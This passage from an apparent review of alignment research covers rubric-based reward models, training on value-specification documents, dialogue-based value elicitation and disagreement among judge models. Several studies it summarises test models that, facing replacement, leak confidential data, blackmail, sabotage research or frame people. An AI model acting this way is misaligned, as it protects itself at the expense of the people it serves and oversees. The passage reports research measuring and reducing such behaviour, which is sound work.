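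The figure of 1,000 examples also excludes the data used to train the teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters. The model that writes the rubrics also reads both answers first, so it can tailor the criteria to the answer it already favours. In one example, a user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer of two answers breaks off in mid-sentence. The rubric calls for a complete summary without unrequested headings or bullet points. Those criteria suit this pair, but they don't define a good summary in general. CDRRM is therefore good evidence that explicit criteria make judging easier to learn, but weaker evidence that a fixed definition of harm would save as many comparisons.

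### Documents that state the values and explain them

Developers can also train a model on text about its intended values before showing it any examples of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether such text can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. In their example chats, an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Its choices could be explained equally well by a preference for affordable things or for American things. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation, had a language model turn each into a varied set of documents, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, while the copy given the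 pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

No number of cheese chats could have distinguished between the two values, so the documents supplied information that the chats lacked. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both.

A second experiment measured the saving in training examples. The test put a model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data. The training conversations were short exchanges without tools. In two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters each, training on documents and then conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but no documents, cut the rates to 48% and 14%.

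Li and colleagues then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a given rate. The reduction was smallest in comparison with training on conversations that included written reasoning. On one model, that training matched the document method at the largest sizes, where both rates were near zero. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run. The reduction also doesn't count the documents, though a language model wrote them and no annotator had to judge them.

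Adding reasons to rules seems to help. The researchers compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the purpose of each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. The older Qwen model misused a safety rule to justify causing harm in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

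Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar results from Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests tempted Claude to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it first on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of such transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

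Just 3 million tokens of a different kind did equally well. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice in line with its constitution. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour, so it had learned more than how to pass the first test. In the last step of making the conversations, Claude reread each one next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. This step was crucial, because without it the rate was 19%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of consulting the constitution from the effect of carefully revising the answer.

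Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training to select good transcripts for the first experiment. This worked even less well than having a language model check that the assistant had resisted the temptation. They suspect that the reward model's scores were unreliable in this unfamiliar setting.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, none of which were about the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't know which features of the stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

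OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less encouraging. Researchers there trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behaved well. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

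On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the two copies trained on documents mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about the subject at all may have mattered more than which behaviour the documents described.

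OpenAI's documents usually gave the fictional AI's reasons, so including reasons can't explain why Anthropic's results were better. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's documents didn't describe the model itself or a specification for it, and that OpenAI didn't follow them with examples of good behaviour. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents alone worked far less well than the combined method. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied a similar combination to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and credits the chat stage with instilling the traits robustly.

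All these experiments trained language models to act, so they are only indirect evidence about how reward models learn to score responses. They also don't settle what side effects the training has. Liu and colleagues found that the written description of a value barely predicts these side effects.

### One person's meaning of "respectful"

Many people have no definition of a value concept until someone asks them about specific cases. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that draws out a definition through dialogue. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, one of which belonged to the agent, and decided whether it behaved respectfully. Each person commented on a few contrasting recordings. A language model guessed which features the person cared about and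 suggested others, and the person replied. The system then asked about the recording it was least certain about. A language model judged new recordings using the whole conversation as its prompt, without any further training.

From four examples per person, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The same method without the guesses and suggestions reached 59%, as did small neural networks trained separately on 30 labels from each person. A network trained on everybody's labels together scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. The participants meant different things. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and only one pair of people relied on the same set of features.

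The dialogue required fewer examples but more time. It took 16 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about eight at the participants' usual speed. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas where someone would die. They agreed more with one another than the first study's participants had, and ordinary labels worked much better than the dialogue. Thirty labels per person, which took about seven minutes, gave personal networks an accuracy of 79%, compared with 65% for an 18-minute dialogue. A newer language model might narrow that gap, since the system ran on GPT-3.5.

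Dialogue can also change the definition it is supposed to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. They labelled the test recordings after the conversation, so some of the system's advantage may come from its influence on their labels. Blair and colleagues consider this revision a benefit, because people often form their preferences by reflecting on cases. That seems right for someone who had never thought about respect among apple pickers, but a developer would want to check that different suggestions lead the same person to a similar definition.

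### Definitions are made of words

The main objection to all these methods is that a definition has to be interpreted too. "Injury without consent" settles the case of the willing adult with a tattoo, but leaves open whether a sixteen-year-old can consent, whether an employee consents under threat of dismissal, and whether a patient consents by signing a form unread. If each question can be answered yes or no, the definition has eight possible readings. Clauses added to settle these questions would contain more words, and the sceptic about rule-following could keep asking what those words mean.

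But the developer doesn't have to start from nothing, because a base model was trained on a great deal of text about consent and probably needs no comparisons to learn that an unconscious person can't give it. A definition therefore moves the problem to words that the model has already learned better, and to cases that come up less often. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test of everyday morality supports this, since an explicit instruction removed nearly all of one reward model's errors. However, the test used fairly clear cases, and the objection is about hard ones.

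*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six judge models on Korean customer-support conversations and found that each was fairly consistent when asked the same thing twice. Repeated verdicts from the same model had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.97, but agreement between models from different companies was only 0.55 with rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English. Asking for an explanation before the verdict raised agreement between these models to 0.64 and 0.78.

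The judges' verdicts on exceptions varied widely. In 36 cases where the customer mentioned the circumstances for an exception only indirectly, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal wording, depending on the model. People often give consent indirectly too. A patient who rolls up a sleeve for an injection has agreed without using the word, and a judge that applies "without consent" literally could count the injection as harm.

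Written principles are also hard to apply when values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about teenage shoplifters without any moral lesson. Three judge models then checked answers from OpenAI's models against that company's published specification. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (kappa). Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

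Judges also disagree about ordinary conversations. A study by He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution as rules and had five models judge chats with real users against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the chats. For a rule requiring answers to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one dissented in over 85%. Five judges deciding by coin toss would disagree 94% of the time, so a verdict on this rule carried little information.

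These figures probably exaggerate the problem for reward models. Most chats have nothing to do with equality, so a judge has to decide whether an answer about a recipe breaks the rule by not mentioning equality. The original principles avoided this question by asking which of two answers was better. Differences in strictness between judges also tend to cancel in a comparison, as they do among human annotators. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges put one model's violation rate on 40 test prompts at 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%, but they ranked the tested models in almost the same order.

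Small changes in wording can remove much of the disagreement. He et al. had a model revise five rules and tested them with one judge prompted to follow twelve styles of legal interpretation. "Must discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty became "must not promote or condone" them, and average disagreement, measured as entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But an answer that ignores cruelty passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one, so part of the consistency came from choosing a rule that is easier to apply.

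The verdict can also depend on which other rules the judge is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification, sometimes one at a time and sometimes together. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but none when given all 57. The judges' overall verdicts contradicted their verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

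Some of that increase comes from false positives adding up across rules. A judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation of each rule would find at least one violation among 57 rules in 44% of cases. But 65% to 79% of the individual rules, depending on the judge, also got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the verdicts were nearly always more lenient when the judge saw the full list. Constitutional AI shows its judge one principle at a time, so its labels should be stricter than those from a judge that reads the entire constitution. Two developers could therefore train different reward models from the same constitution.

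Liao and colleagues trained one judge to match its overall verdicts to its separate ones, which cut contradictions on new cases from 70.9% to 37.5%. This training treats the stricter reading as correct, though they acknowledge that training in the other direction would be equally valid. Rewriting the rules also helped. The two best versions, which stated what rules take priority and when exceptions apply, removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of cases and created one in 4%.

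Disagreement among judges can also show where a definition still needs human verdicts. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a policy's ambiguity by how much people would disagree when applying it to concrete cases. A developer could give several judge models the same definition of harm and have annotators decide the cases where the models disagree, such as the employee who agrees under threat of dismissal. The developer could then add each decision to the definition as a worked example or a new clause.
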